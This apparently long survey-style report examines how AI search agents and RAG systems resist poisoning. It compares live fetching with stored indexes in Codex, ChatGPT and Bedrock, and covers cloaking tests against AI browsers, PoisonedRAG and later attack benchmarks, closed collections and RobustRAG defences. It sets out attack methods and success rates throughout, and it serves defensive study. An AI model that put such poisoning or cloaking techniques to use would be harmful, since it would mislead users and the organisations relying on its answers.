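Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI answers as search spam, and sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reported in May that the wording followed the BBC investigation, and that Google says the wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. Under the same policy, Google generally presumes a new page to be as good as the rest of its site. This helps honest new pages on a respected site, but it could also help a planted post on a popular forum. PPC Land, a trade publication, adds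 that Google has previously announced spam rules well before it had systems to enforce them at scale.

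## Live pages compared with a stored index

Google's spam rules govern the pages in its search index. But an agent that opens one of those pages live may receive text that Google has never processed, because a site can change a page at any time. Stored-index retrieval closes this gap by giving the agent the copy that a crawler saved. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. The crawler captured the page before the user asked, so the site can't tailor the text to that request.
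2. Crawling and ranking keep out some bad pages.
3. The provider can inspect a stored copy and withdraw it for every user at once.
4. No request goes to outside websites while the agent works, so a misled agent can't leak data through one.

Each premise can be true without the others. For example, an index could keep every request inside the provider's system and still be full of false product reviews.

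### Codex's search modes

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. It edits files, runs commands and looks things up on the web, for example to check how a piece of software works. OpenAI's *Config basics*, a guide to Codex's settings, described three search modes in April 2026:

- Cached mode, the default, returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains and fetches no live pages.
- Live mode fetches the most recent text from the web.
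- Disabled mode turns the search tool off.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, cached mode "reduces exposure" to malicious instructions on live pages, but users should still treat search results as "untrusted". OpenAI gives no figure for the reduction, and its statement covers only prompt injection, not false claims.

Codex's default for web search depends on what else it is allowed to do. It normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether its commands can reach the network. When a user gives it full access instead, web search defaults to live results. Unless someone changes that setting, Codex therefore reads less controlled text when it can do more damage.

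OpenAI says administrators can block live search, even in full-access sessions, by allowing only cached search. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its own use of Codex, and the settings it published include this restriction. But it combined the restriction with a sandbox, a list of permitted network destinations and a review of risky actions, so its experience can't show how much protection cached search adds.

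Vaughan, in *Indexed Web Search*, reports that version 0.142.0 of Codex added a fourth web search mode, called indexed, on June 22, 2026. The post, on an independent site about Codex, cites OpenAI's changelog and a change to Codex's public code. In indexed mode, searches run live, but Codex can open only the addresses that OpenAI's server approves, and users can't add their own. OpenAI's documentation for a different product, the Agents API, lists live, cached and disabled modes but no indexed mode.

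If Codex fetches approved pages live, as Vaughan's account implies, a site owner or forum member could still change the text on a page after OpenAI has approved its address. Vaughan acknowledges that live search snippets can also carry instructions.

Vaughan rates the risk of prompt injection as "minimal" in cached mode, "low" in indexed mode and "high" in live mode. These ratings are one writer's opinion and are not based on tests. Vaughan also calls cached content "sanitised" and "pre-screened", but OpenAI's two guides describe the results as "pre-indexed", which means only that a crawler collected the page earlier, not that anyone removed hostile text from it.

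### Offline web search in ChatGPT

OpenAI offers a similar restriction to some organisations that use ChatGPT, including businesses, universities, healthcare providers and government bodies. *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains that ChatGPT searches only OpenAI's indexed and cached content and can't retrieve pages outside it. Some regulated organisations have the restriction by default, and others get it as part of Lockdown Mode, a broader set of security restrictions.

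OpenAI presents offline search mainly as a way to meet rules on governance and data handling. It warns that the feature "does not eliminate all risk", because saved pages can still contain inaccurate or outdated information or malicious instructions. This warning covers both false-content poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

ChatGPT may not show users when a search is offline, although they might notice that some results are old or that certain pages won't open. The offline setting applies only to web search, so apps that an organisation has connected to ChatGPT may still bring in text from elsewhere.

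### Different defaults for different customers

OpenAI makes the opposite choice for developers who build their own applications. Its Responses API, which their programs use to send requests to its models, uses live access by default. Developers can switch to cached content with one setting, but OpenAI notes that an older version of the search tool ignores the setting and keeps live access on. A developer who added the setting to an application that uses the older version might wrongly believe that the application had stopped reading live pages.

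Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, used to open only saved copies of web pages, as AWS documented in August 2026. AWS now says Bedrock also fetches a page live when the customer permits it and Amazon has no suitable copy. One answer can therefore combine month-old text from one site with text that another site changed a minute ago.

Conflicting settings can leave an agent with neither live pages nor saved copies. Bedrock requests have external access turned on by default, but Amazon's standard access policy doesn't grant it. Every attempt to open a page then fails before the software looks for a saved copy. The model can still answer from search snippets, up to 11 per search by default, and add citations. AWS warns that the model may not mention the failure, and that a citation doesn't prove the agent opened the page. Customers who explicitly turn external access off get the saved copies.

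| Product | What the agent reads by default | Other documented choices |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in its usual sandbox | Stored results | Live; disabled; indexed, according to Vaughan |
| Codex with full access | Live results | The same modes, if the user or an administrator selects one |
| ChatGPT with offline web search | Stored results | Live search, where the organisation permits it |
| OpenAI's Responses API | Live results | Stored results |
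| OpenAI's Agents API | Live results, once a developer adds web search | Stored results; disabled |
| Amazon Bedrock with the standard policy | Snippets from Amazon's index, while page fetches fail | Saved copies only; or saved copies first and live pages when none exists |
| Codex on Amazon Bedrock | Stored results | None described |

Anthropic's fetch tool also keeps saved pages, but for efficiency rather than security. OpenAI seems to regard the decision as a trade-off, since it restricts search for a coding agent and for regulated organisations but gives other developers live pages by default.

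### Cloaking

A program that requests a web page usually identifies itself to the server, which can use that to decide what to send. Sending different visitors different text is called cloaking. Website owners have long shown search crawlers a special version of a page to rank higher, according to The Hacker News's report on a newer variant aimed at AI systems.

SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) demonstrated this variant in two tests. SPLX, which sells security products for AI systems, first built a website for a fictional designer. Human visitors saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI visitors received a profile that accused the designer of sabotaging products and behaving unethically. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the accusations, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged the discrepancy.

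The second test used a made-up job advert and five fictional candidates. Four of the résumés were the same for every visitor, but AI visitors received a version of the fifth, Natalie Carter's, with grander job titles and extra claims about leadership. Atlas gave Carter 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first, ten points ahead of the next candidate. SPLX then downloaded the résumés that people saw and gave them to the same model. Carter's score dropped to 26, the lowest of the five, while the other four scores stayed the same.

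The altered résumé contained no instructions, so this was false-content poisoning. SPLX did not compare live pages with a stored index, though. The model read a different résumé in each condition, and the inflated one would probably have scored just as well from a saved copy. SPLX also reports only one ranking for each condition, which is too few to estimate how often such an attack would succeed.

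### Which design cloaking affects more

A live fetch gives a site more control than a stored index does over what an agent reads. The server handles each request separately, so it can send an accurate page to a search engine's crawler and a false one to an agent. Agents that search an index and then fetch pages live are particularly vulnerable, because the search engine ranks the accurate page highly but the agent reads the false one.

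During a live visit, the site also sees which of its pages the agent opens and when, and could choose its text accordingly. For instance, it might show one comparison page to an agent that has already opened a vendor's price list and a different one to an agent that has just arrived. Retrieval from a stored index prevents this, because the site had to settle on its text before the user asked.

A stored index doesn't prevent a site from showing false text to the crawler, which the site can tell apart from OpenAI's program for live visits. If the crawler saves that text, everyone whose question brings up the saved copy receives it.

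Cloaking is therefore a greater threat to live fetching than to a stored index when an attacker wants to mislead particular visitors or react to what an agent is doing. A stored index offers little advantage against a false claim aimed at everyone, such as a fake antivirus review, and can spread the claim more widely.

An index provider could check for cloaking by requesting a page a second time without identifying itself as a crawler and comparing the two versions. Honest pages also vary with a visitor's language, location or device, so a difference would be a reason to investigate but would not prove deception. OpenAI's and Amazon's guides to their search tools describe no such check.

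### What the delay achieves

A delay between crawl and question seems to protect users from a page that somebody alters only briefly. Suppose a hacker puts false text on a vendor's page for *d* days, and a crawler saves the page every *T* days. Suppose also that *d* is shorter than *T* and that the hacker's timing has nothing to do with the crawler's. The chance that a crawl falls during those *d* days is *d*/*T*. If it does, the false copy stays in the index for *T* days, until the next crawl replaces it. The average time for which the stored copy is false is therefore

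(*d*/*T*) × *T* = *d*,

which is exactly how long the live page was false.

If the alteration lasts one day and the crawler returns every ten days, the index misses it nine times out of ten. In the remaining case, it keeps the false text for ten days. If questions arrive at a steady rate, the expected number of misled users is therefore the same with a stored index as with live pages.

A provider can improve on this average by using the delay to filter pages or by withdrawing a bad copy before the next crawl. A site that recognises the crawler can make the average worse, because it can time the poisoning to match the crawl. Real crawlers also don't keep to a fixed schedule, and OpenAI says that how often it refreshes a page depends partly on the page's popularity.

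### What crawling and ranking keep out

Search results can't include pages that no crawler has found. For this reason, almost none of the false claims that Guerra and colleagues published on new, hard-to-find sites appeared in chatbots' answers, but true claims on those sites would have been left out too.

Much of this protection comes from searching an index, so an agent that searches Google and opens the results live benefits from the same filtering. Restricting the agent to saved copies adds protection mainly when it follows links or receives an address from the user, since a live fetch could then reach pages that the crawler never saved.

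Attackers can also benefit from the ranking by manipulating it, as the criminals behind the fake DeBank site did, or by posting on pages that already rank well, as in the Cornell Tech simulation.

Developers can also give the Responses API a list of up to 100 sites to allow or block. A company could, for example, limit an agent to the official documentation of the software it uses. Experiments should test the effect of this filter separately from the effect of using stored pages instead of live ones. If an agent does well with saved copies from ten trusted sites, the reason might be the choice of sites rather than the use of saved copies.

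### Instructions in saved copies

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections in pages saved by Common Crawl, so collecting and storing those pages had not removed the instructions.

A stored index can preserve injections that have since disappeared from the live web. By January 2026, about a third of the rechecked injections were gone. A system still answering from the October 2025 archive would have kept reading them, while a live fetch would have avoided them. A commercial provider may refresh its copies sooner or screen them for injections, but OpenAI's warning about malicious instructions in its own saved content suggests that it doesn't expect to catch them all.

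How a provider saves a page could also matter. If the software keeps only the text a person would see, it drops instructions in headers and code comments. But saving hidden text as plain text could make an injection more effective, because small open models followed injections most often in that format.

### Inspecting and withdrawing a copy

A provider controls its saved copies, so it can remove a poisoned copy and protect everyone who would have retrieved it. With live pages, it can only block the address, and the site may move the text to another address. Saved copies also help investigators find out what misled an agent. If a site deletes a false review within an hour, the provider still has the version the agent read.

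Both benefits depend on records that customers don't always get. OpenAI's offline search may not show when the crawler saved a page, and the company advises against using it as evidence of what a page said at a particular moment. The Responses API can list every address the model consulted, including any it didn't cite, but the list doesn't contain the pages' text. AWS customers can turn on a log that records whether each fetched page came from the cache or the live web.

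The provider also can't withdraw a poisoned copy until a user or an automated check notices the problem. Until then, the shared copy can mislead everyone who asks a related question. An injection that makes an assistant answer in rhyme will attract complaints, but one that makes it give the wrong release year may not.

### Requests that leave the system

The claim that requests stay inside the system is the best supported of the four premises, because it follows from how the software works. AWS warns that an agent making live requests could leak data from a query by encoding it in a web address. When a customer turns external access off, Bedrock's search and fetch tools contact only Amazon's index and saved copies, so no outside website receives a request.

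This covers only the search tool. Codex can also run commands on a computer, and a separate setting controls whether those commands can reach the network. Network access is off by default, but a programmer who turns it on could have cached search and live network access at the same time. OpenAI describes offline search in ChatGPT cautiously, as designed to help "reduce the chance" that queries reach a live external search provider. Blocking outside requests also doesn't correct a false page already in the index.

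### What a stored index costs

Saved pages can be out of date. OpenAI doesn't guarantee when it will refresh any particular page, and it recommends live search for the latest information. Someone choosing an antivirus program could get last month's price from an old page, or miss a security flaw that researchers found yesterday. The page may have been accurate when the crawler saved it, but an agent that relies on it now makes the same mistake as in the experiment by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, where a true statement answered a slightly different question.

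Corrections reach the index late for the same reason. If a crawler visited a page every ten days, a correction published there at a random moment would wait five days on average. For example, a system that relied on saved copies could not have used the BBC's story about the invented hot-dog champion until a crawler had collected it.

Coverage is uneven too. OpenAI lists several reasons why a page might be missing or stale:

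- The site blocks crawlers, or its defences against bots turn them away.
- The page requires a login or changes for each user.
- The text depends on code that runs when the page loads.
- The page is new, rarely visited or hard to reach from the rest of the site.

Some of these gaps could help attackers. When a publisher blocks AI crawlers, its honest reviews stay out of the index, but a scammer who wants to influence AI answers has good reason to let the crawlers in. On a topic with few sources, losing one reliable article may create a data void. No measurements from OpenAI or Amazon show how often this happens.

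When offline search can't find a page, OpenAI suggests that users upload the document, paste in the text, try another address or use live search if their organisation permits it. These workarounds are sensible, but most bring in text that never passed through the index. Users are most likely to need them for obscure or recent information.

### The missing comparison

The main studies of false claims in search results don't show whether stored pages are safer than live ones. Shah and Ozgur, Salesforce, and Bi and colleagues all used fixed collections, with no live version for comparison. Guerra and colleagues tested commercial chatbots on real pages, but did not control whether a chatbot read the current page or a saved copy. SPLX changed the text between its two conditions. OpenAI and Amazon publish no attack success rates alongside their descriptions of stored search. A less prominent study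 may have tested attacks on the same model with both live pages and a stored index, but the providers' case for stored pages currently rests on reasoning about exposure, not a measured difference.

A fair test would need invented websites on a closed network, so that real users couldn't come across the false pages. Researchers would give one model the same questions and the same prompt in three arrangements: following links between live pages, searching an index and then fetching pages live, and reading only saved copies. The two arrangements with a search tool should use the same ranking software, because otherwise the effect of better ranking could be mistaken for a benefit of storage. Each question would also need runs without poisoned text, to measure the mistakes the model makes anyway.

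The timing of the poisoned text would have to vary, because it determines which version of the page contains it:

| When or to whom the site shows poisoned text | Live page poisoned? | Stored copy poisoned? |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone, since before the crawl | Yes | Yes |
| To everyone, but only after the crawl | Yes | No |
| To everyone, until just after the crawl | No | Yes |
| Only to live AI visitors | Yes | No |
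| Only to the crawler | No | Yes |

For an agent that opens a given page, let *L* be the event that the live version is poisoned and *S* the event that the stored copy is. Then

Pr[*L*] − Pr[*S*] = Pr[*L* and not *S*] − Pr[*S* and not *L*].

Pages poisoned in both versions expose an agent either way, so a stored index reduces exposure only if more pages are poisoned in the live version alone than in the stored copy alone. Khodayari and colleagues found injections that had disappeared by January, and those pages would be poisoned only in the stored copy. They rechecked only pages already known to contain an injection, so they couldn't count pages that had gained one since October.

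Laboratory experiments can't measure these proportions, because the researchers decide how many pages of each kind to create. They would need a second study of the pages that agents retrieve in ordinary use. For each page, they could compare the provider's saved copy with the text the site sends at the same moment to an AI agent and to an ordinary browser. This would show how often the versions differ, and reviewing the differences would show how many were deceptive.

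The laboratory test would then show whether a model that has read poisoned text responds differently when the text comes from a live page than when it comes from a stored copy. Researchers should report this separately for instructions and false claims, and separately from exposure. The experiment would need to be fairly large. If live pages misled the agent in 10% of runs and stored copies in 5%, about 430 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Some of the questions should have answers that changed after the crawl, so that the results also show how often outdated copies misinform users without any attack.

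## Retrieval from a closed collection

While a stored index limits when strangers can change what an agent reads, a closed collection lets only authorised people add or edit documents, and the system answers from nothing else. This is the strongest form of grounding because it restricts who can write the pages as well as which pages the system can use.

When an assistant retrieves only from a closed collection, the public can't add text for it to find. A scammer who wants a company's assistant to recommend an invented antivirus program can't do so by posting on a forum. Cloaking and manipulated search rankings also stop working, because no outside server supplies the text and no public search engine ranks it.

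Closing a collection to the public doesn't protect it from insiders. An employee with editing rights, or anyone who takes over that employee's account, can plant a false document. Authorised staff can also import something an outsider wrote. Records also go wrong without an attacker, when somebody mistypes a figure or forgets to replace an old document. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark of these ordinary faults, notes that almost all evaluations of RAG assume a clean collection.

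### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested what happens once false text is in the collection. They posted the paper in February 2024, and Zou and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Their imagined attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, and wants the system to give that answer whenever someone asks the question. A planted text has to meet two conditions:

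1. Retrieval: the retriever, the software that selects passages, must rank the text among the few it gives to the model.
2. Generation: after reading the text, the model must give the attacker's answer.

These conditions correspond to exposure and persuasion, and neither is enough alone. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answered from Wikipedia, the researchers compared their method with others that met only one condition or neither. Texts that the retriever always found but that asserted no answer produced the wrong answer 3% of the time. Texts designed to force the wrong answer succeeded 2% of the time because the retriever never found them.

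In the main test, the researchers planted five texts for each question, and the retriever gave the model the five passages most similar to the question. They used 100 questions per collection and eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The attacker couldn't read the collection or query the model. The table gives the results for an attacker who also knew nothing about the retriever.

| Question set | Clean texts in the collection | Planted share of what the model read | Attack success rate across the eight models |
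|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 89–96% |

Five texts were only about two of every million in the smallest collection, but they made up nearly all the text given to the model, so the collection's size offered little protection. The attack worked just as well on a chatbot that used 21 million passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with success rates of 94–100%.

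The planted texts also didn't change any of the answers to 1,000 questions that Zou and colleagues hadn't targeted. An IT department that tested its assistant on a sample of ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

The attack was weaker when the model had more genuine text. An agent that could search repeatedly gave the wrong answer in 52–72% of cases, depending on the question set. With 50 retrieved passages instead of five, about a tenth of the passages were false, but the rate of wrong answers on HotpotQA fell only to 41%.

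### Later tests

Those early figures came from conditions that favoured the attacker. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that when planted texts dominate the retrieved passages, an experiment can't show whether a model can weigh conflicting evidence.

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with GPT-4o-mini and got a 62% success rate on Natural Questions. Zou and colleagues had reported 97% for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Zhang's team then expanded the collections with more passages containing the correct answers. The table also includes CorruptRAG-AK, a later method meant to make each planted text more persuasive.

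| Method and question set | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, MS-MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

In the original Natural Questions collection, the retriever usually found only one correct passage per question, so many of the passages it returned could be false. The expanded collections gave the model several correct passages to counter the false ones.

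A closed collection may look more like the original than like the expansions. Organisations try to state each rule in only one official document, so that copies don't end up contradicting each other. Restricting write access makes it harder to plant a false document, but one that does get in could have very few other documents competing with it.

Other studies suggest that attackers need fewer planted texts than the early work assumed. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which manipulated answers on several question sets with only one planted text per question. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also succeeded with a single document, on more complex questions.

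Korn tested the CorruptRAG-AK attack on GPT-5-mini, with one false document per question among 2.68 million passages and ten passages retrieved at a time. Across 921 questions, plain RAG gave the false answer 83.0% of the time, an agent that could search again did so 45.9% of the time, and a third design, which read about 2,600 passages per question, did so 27.0% of the time. All three answered about 92% of the questions correctly when the collection was clean. The third design may have resisted the attack best because it reasoned differently or because it read far more true text, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

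Korn also planted wrong passages, written without any tricks, to imitate the outdated or mistaken entries that companies accumulate. These misled plain RAG in 32.8% of cases and the agent in 11.4%. A language model wrote each passage to answer the test question, so real stale records, which people wrote for other purposes, might mislead these systems less often. The result still matters for closed collections because such errors can get in without an attacker.

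Newer models resist false documents better, but not reliably. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared five ways of writing a single false document on eight models. On a group of four cheaper or older models, the average success rates of the five methods ranged from 55% to 84%. On GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, they ranged from 43% to 65%. Against GPT-5.5, success varied from 29% to 91% depending on the method and question set, and the most effective documents presented the false answer as a recent update. A model can't easily reject such a claim from memory, because collections are used partly to supply facts newer than its training data. None of the eight models came from Anthropic, whose Claude resisted markedly better than the other models in the 2025 benchmark.

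The way researchers count successes can inflate these rates. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) measured the size of this effect in Llama 3 8B, a small open model. With one false passage, 60 of 100 HotpotQA responses contained the attacker's answer, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it, with nine more unclear. With five false passages, 96 contained it and 77 were judged to endorse it. The paper's figures also imply that at least 13 of the 100 responses contained the attacker's words without any planted passages.

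The problem seems smaller for GPT-5-mini. Korn excluded responses that also reached the correct answer, while Zhurekbay and colleagues searched for the words, but both got 83% for CorruptRAG-AK on Natural Questions.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to a company's files. Most of these collections consist of Wikipedia passages, and *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats a collection's subject matter as a main influence on how hard poisoning is to detect. It describes one filter that had little effect on technical texts. *Confundo* (2026) argues that existing methods "fail to capture the true risk" of RAG under realistic conditions.

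### The attacker who can already write

All these experiments begin with the false text already in the collection. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), which studies a library of rules that guides an AI system, explicitly assumes that the attacker has "write access". A sceptic could object that the whole purpose of a closed collection is to keep attackers from writing to it, so the experiments remove the protection they are supposed to measure.

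The objection is easier to assess with the steps written out. Let *W* be the event that the attacker's text gets into the collection, *R* the event that the retriever passes it to the model, and *G* the event that the model then gives the false answer. The chance that all three happen is

Pr[*W*, *R* and *G*] = Pr[*W*] × Pr[*R* | *W*] × Pr[*G* | *W* and *R*].

The experiments assume that the poisoned text is already in the collection (Pr[*W*] = 1) and measure how often it is retrieved and then produces a false answer. The retriever found about 61.5% of Korn's ordinary wrong passages, and plain RAG gave the false answer in 52.1% of those cases, so about 32% of the passages led to a false answer. If an outsider's text got into a well-guarded collection only once in a hundred attempts, the overall chance of a false answer would be about 0.3%. The sceptic can add that an insider with editing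 rights doesn't need a language model to cause harm, because they could change the list of approved software directly and mislead everyone who opens it.

Many company collections are less closed than their owners think. *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, lists helpdesk tickets, wiki edits, customer feedback and shared notes as ways for other people to add text. Zhurekbay and colleagues mention company wikis, shared documentation and information imported from third parties. An assistant that searches a mailbox can retrieve text sent by anyone who knows the address, as the email attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot showed. For a collection like that, Pr[*W*] may be close to 1.

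Each side is right about a different kind of collection. A folder that automatically takes in customers' tickets isn't closed, even if only employees can open it, because people without authorisation can add to it. The reply therefore shows that organisations can confuse limits on who can read a collection with limits on who can add to it, but not that limiting who can add to it fails. Zhurekbay and colleagues and Korn name the routes but don't measure how often attackers use them, so Pr[*W*] in real companies remains a guess.

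Imported documents are a difficult intermediate case, because an authorised person adds them but an outsider wrote them. When a technician files a vendor's brochure, perhaps without reading it closely, the vendor's claims enter the collection with the company's apparent approval. A record of who filed each document would identify the technician, but a reader would need to know that the vendor wrote the brochure to judge its claims.

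### A scale of write access

Sorting systems into "grounded" and "ungrounded" hides these differences. The table lists six typical collections roughly from most open to most restricted, although a badly managed collection can easily be more open than a carefully managed one of the kind above it.

| Collection | Who can get text into it | How false text could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Live Wikipedia | Almost anyone, on most pages | An edit that volunteers haven't yet removed |
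| Saved copy of Wikipedia | The same people, up to the date of the copy | An edit that was online on that date |
| Company archive that takes in email and tickets | Anyone who can send the company a message | The message itself |
| Company wiki | Most employees, and anyone who takes over an account | A false edit, or text pasted from the web |
| Folder with a few named editors | Those editors | An imported document that nobody checked |
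| Medical guideline library | A small editorial group | An editor's mistake or dishonesty, or guidance that nobody has replaced |

Attackers can poison a system that answers only from Wikipedia, because the public can edit the articles. Such a system seems well grounded because the articles cite sources, volunteers watch for bad edits, and the system never reads the rest of the web. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In their experiment, they added their texts directly to a database built from a saved copy instead of editing Wikipedia. Volunteers therefore had no chance to remove the texts, and the experiment didn't measure how long such edits would survive. Like any stored copy of the open web, a saved copy of Wikipedia blocks later edits but keeps any vandalism present when it was made.

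A company wiki is closed to the public but open to most of the staff. Its edit history usually shows who changed a page, which should discourage employees from planting lies under their own names but does less to stop someone using a stolen account. Unintentional faults may be the greater problem in practice. Korn lists outdated documents, incorrect entries and conflicting versions of a policy as corruption that companies face whether or not anyone attacks them. If the wiki has two pages on approved antivirus software, an assistant may retrieve the older one, and its wording may not look suspicious.

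The medical library is the best protected of the six against outsiders, and its errors could do the most harm. A small group approves each document, perhaps after months of review. An attacker would have to corrupt that group, its software or one of the sources it trusts. But guidance goes out of date, and a correct recommendation for adults may be wrong for a child. Zhang, Huang and colleagues provoked this second kind of error with true documents about related questions, and restricting who writes the documents does not prevent it.

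A collection of building regulations resembles this library. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reviews earlier work on poisoning and reports that nobody had examined whether a RAG system attributes a value to the regulation that governs it, even without an attacker. A similar error for a doctor would be a dose limit quoted from the wrong guideline. The paper also cites an argument that equal attack success rates can hide very unequal consequences. For example, a library that gives one wrong dose in a thousand answers may be more dangerous than a Wikipedia chatbot that gets ten film dates wrong.

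Different defences suit different places on the scale. Near the top, false text is certain to arrive and the system has to cope with it. Some methods for doing so have a proven limit on how much a given number of corrupted passages can change an answer. Near the bottom, most of the work is ordinary record-keeping, such as setting expiry dates for documents, having a second person approve changes, and removing old accounts promptly.

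### What a closed collection can't answer

Limiting an agent to a closed collection keeps out strangers' pages, including the useful ones. A company's list of approved software can't show how a permitted program compares with its rivals today, or whether other customers have had trouble since the latest update. A company folder is also unlikely to contain criticism of the people who maintain it. If the IT department chose a bad program, its files may not include the review that would reveal this.

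The documents in a closed collection can settle some questions, such as what a company's policy is, what terms a signed contract contains or how an official guideline is currently worded. The collection cannot replace the web when answers change faster than its editors can update it, when a question requires comparing options across a whole market or drawing on many people's experience, or when nobody anticipated the question.

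The retriever may fail to pass the model an answer that is in the collection. Korn started with 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, and the retriever placed a passage marked as correct evidence in its top ten for only about 1,070 of them (31%). Some of the other questions may have had usable passages that nobody had marked. Without any attack, Zou and colleagues' system answered 70–83% of its test questions correctly, but it used collections made for those question sets, whereas an organisation's files won't have been assembled with its users' questions in mind.

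Attack success rates don't measure this loss. The construction-regulation paper points out that the usual definition counts a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can reach a near-zero rate by refusing most questions. A system limited to a closed collection can also lower its rate by leaving questions unanswered. Suppose a system answers 10 of 100 questions and gives the attacker's answer to five of those. Its attack success rate is 5%, although half of its answers are wrong. A fair comparison with a web agent would also report how many questions each system answered and how many it answered correctly.

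When the collection has no answer, the safest response is to say so. The model may instead answer from its training, which nobody in the organisation has approved, or the employee may give up and ask a public chatbot. Some designers have the system search the web when the collection has no answer. The system can then answer more questions, but strangers can again influence those answers by publishing web pages, and the organisation's own documents contain nothing to contradict what they publish.

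## Checking sources against one another

A system that searches the web when its own collection has no answer will sometimes retrieve poisoned pages. Some defences try, after retrieval, to stop a few bad pages from deciding the answer, mostly by comparing what different pages support. These defences work only if genuine pages outnumber poisoned ones.

### Answering from each passage separately

Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one context window, where a single bad passage can affect how the model reads the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG that keeps the passages apart:

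1. Software divides the passages into groups, by default one passage per group.
2. The model answers the question once for each group, without seeing the others.
3. Software combines the separate answers into one.

RobustRAG has the model answer separately from each group of retrieved passages, so a corrupted passage can spoil only its own group's answer. For multiple-choice questions, it then takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "2009" and "it came out in 2009" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, discards the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest, without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next word.

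### Ten passages, two of them corrupted

Suppose someone asks when an antivirus program first came out, and the correct year is 2009. The system retrieves eight genuine passages and two poisoned ones. Each passage in which the model finds an answer gets one vote. The attacker does best by giving both poisoned votes to the wrong year that has the most votes from genuine passages.

| Votes from the eight genuine passages | Lead of 2009 | Worst result after two corrupted votes | Can the attacker stop 2009 from winning? |
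|---|---|---|---|
| Six for 2009, one for 2011, one without an answer | 5 | 6–3 | No |
| Three for 2009, five without an answer | 3 | 3–2 | No |
| Three for 2009, one for 2011, four without an answer | 2 | 3–3 | Yes, by forcing a tie |
| Four for 2009, three for 2011, one without an answer | 1 | 4–5 | Yes |

The result is safe when *a* − *b* > *c*, where *a* is the number of genuine votes for the winner, *b* is the number for the runner-up and *c* is the number of passages the attacker controls. A winner with three genuine votes can therefore be safer than one with four, if fewer genuine votes go to its runner-up.

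An attacker who can edit pages already in the top ten, such as forum threads, is more dangerous. Each edit can move a vote from the answer 2009 to a rival answer, cutting 2009's lead by two. To be sure of withstanding two edits, 2009 must lead by more than four votes among the original ten passages.

In the keyword version, a keyword survives by default if it appears in a fifth of the answers, or in three answers if that is fewer. With ten answers, two are enough, so two corrupted passages that lead to the same false keyword could get it into the final step. A higher threshold would block that keyword, but would also discard correct keywords that few passages mention.

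### What the certificate covers and what it costs

For each test question, Xiang and colleagues calculated whether any possible text in the corrupted passages could make the answer wrong. If none could, the question counts towards "certifiable accuracy". This guarantee covers both instructions and false claims, wherever the corrupted passages rank, and it holds against an attacker who knows the question and how the defence works.

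The guarantee holds only up to a fixed number of corrupted passages, which was one in ten in the main tests. With five in ten, no question had a guarantee. Calculating the guarantee also requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean, so researchers can do it on a benchmark, but a company can't do it for a customer's question. A user therefore can't tell whether the guarantee covers a particular answer. The guarantee also doesn't correct errors in genuine pages, so if most of them gave the wrong year, the vote would select it.

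The table gives results for Llama 2, a small open model, using majority voting for multiple choice and the keyword version for everything else. Each of the first three rows shows percentages of 100 questions. The last row shows a quality score out of 100, averaged over 50 biographies.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed with one corrupted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
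| RealtimeQA (news questions), multiple choice | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The guaranteed figures are worst cases. When the researchers ran two actual attacks on the short-answer news questions, RobustRAG still answered 64% correctly.

Without an attack, RobustRAG lowered scores slightly for short answers and more for biographies, where a list of keywords loses much of the content. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, found larger drops when they tested the keyword version on other models and up to 500 questions per set. On Natural Questions, accuracy without an attack fell from 56.2% to 46.4% for Mistral-7B and from 66.6% to 60.4% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's biography score fell from 81.0 to 61.2. Three of RobustRAG's creators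 also worked on this study, which makes its poor results for RobustRAG more credible, although the study promotes a successor to it.

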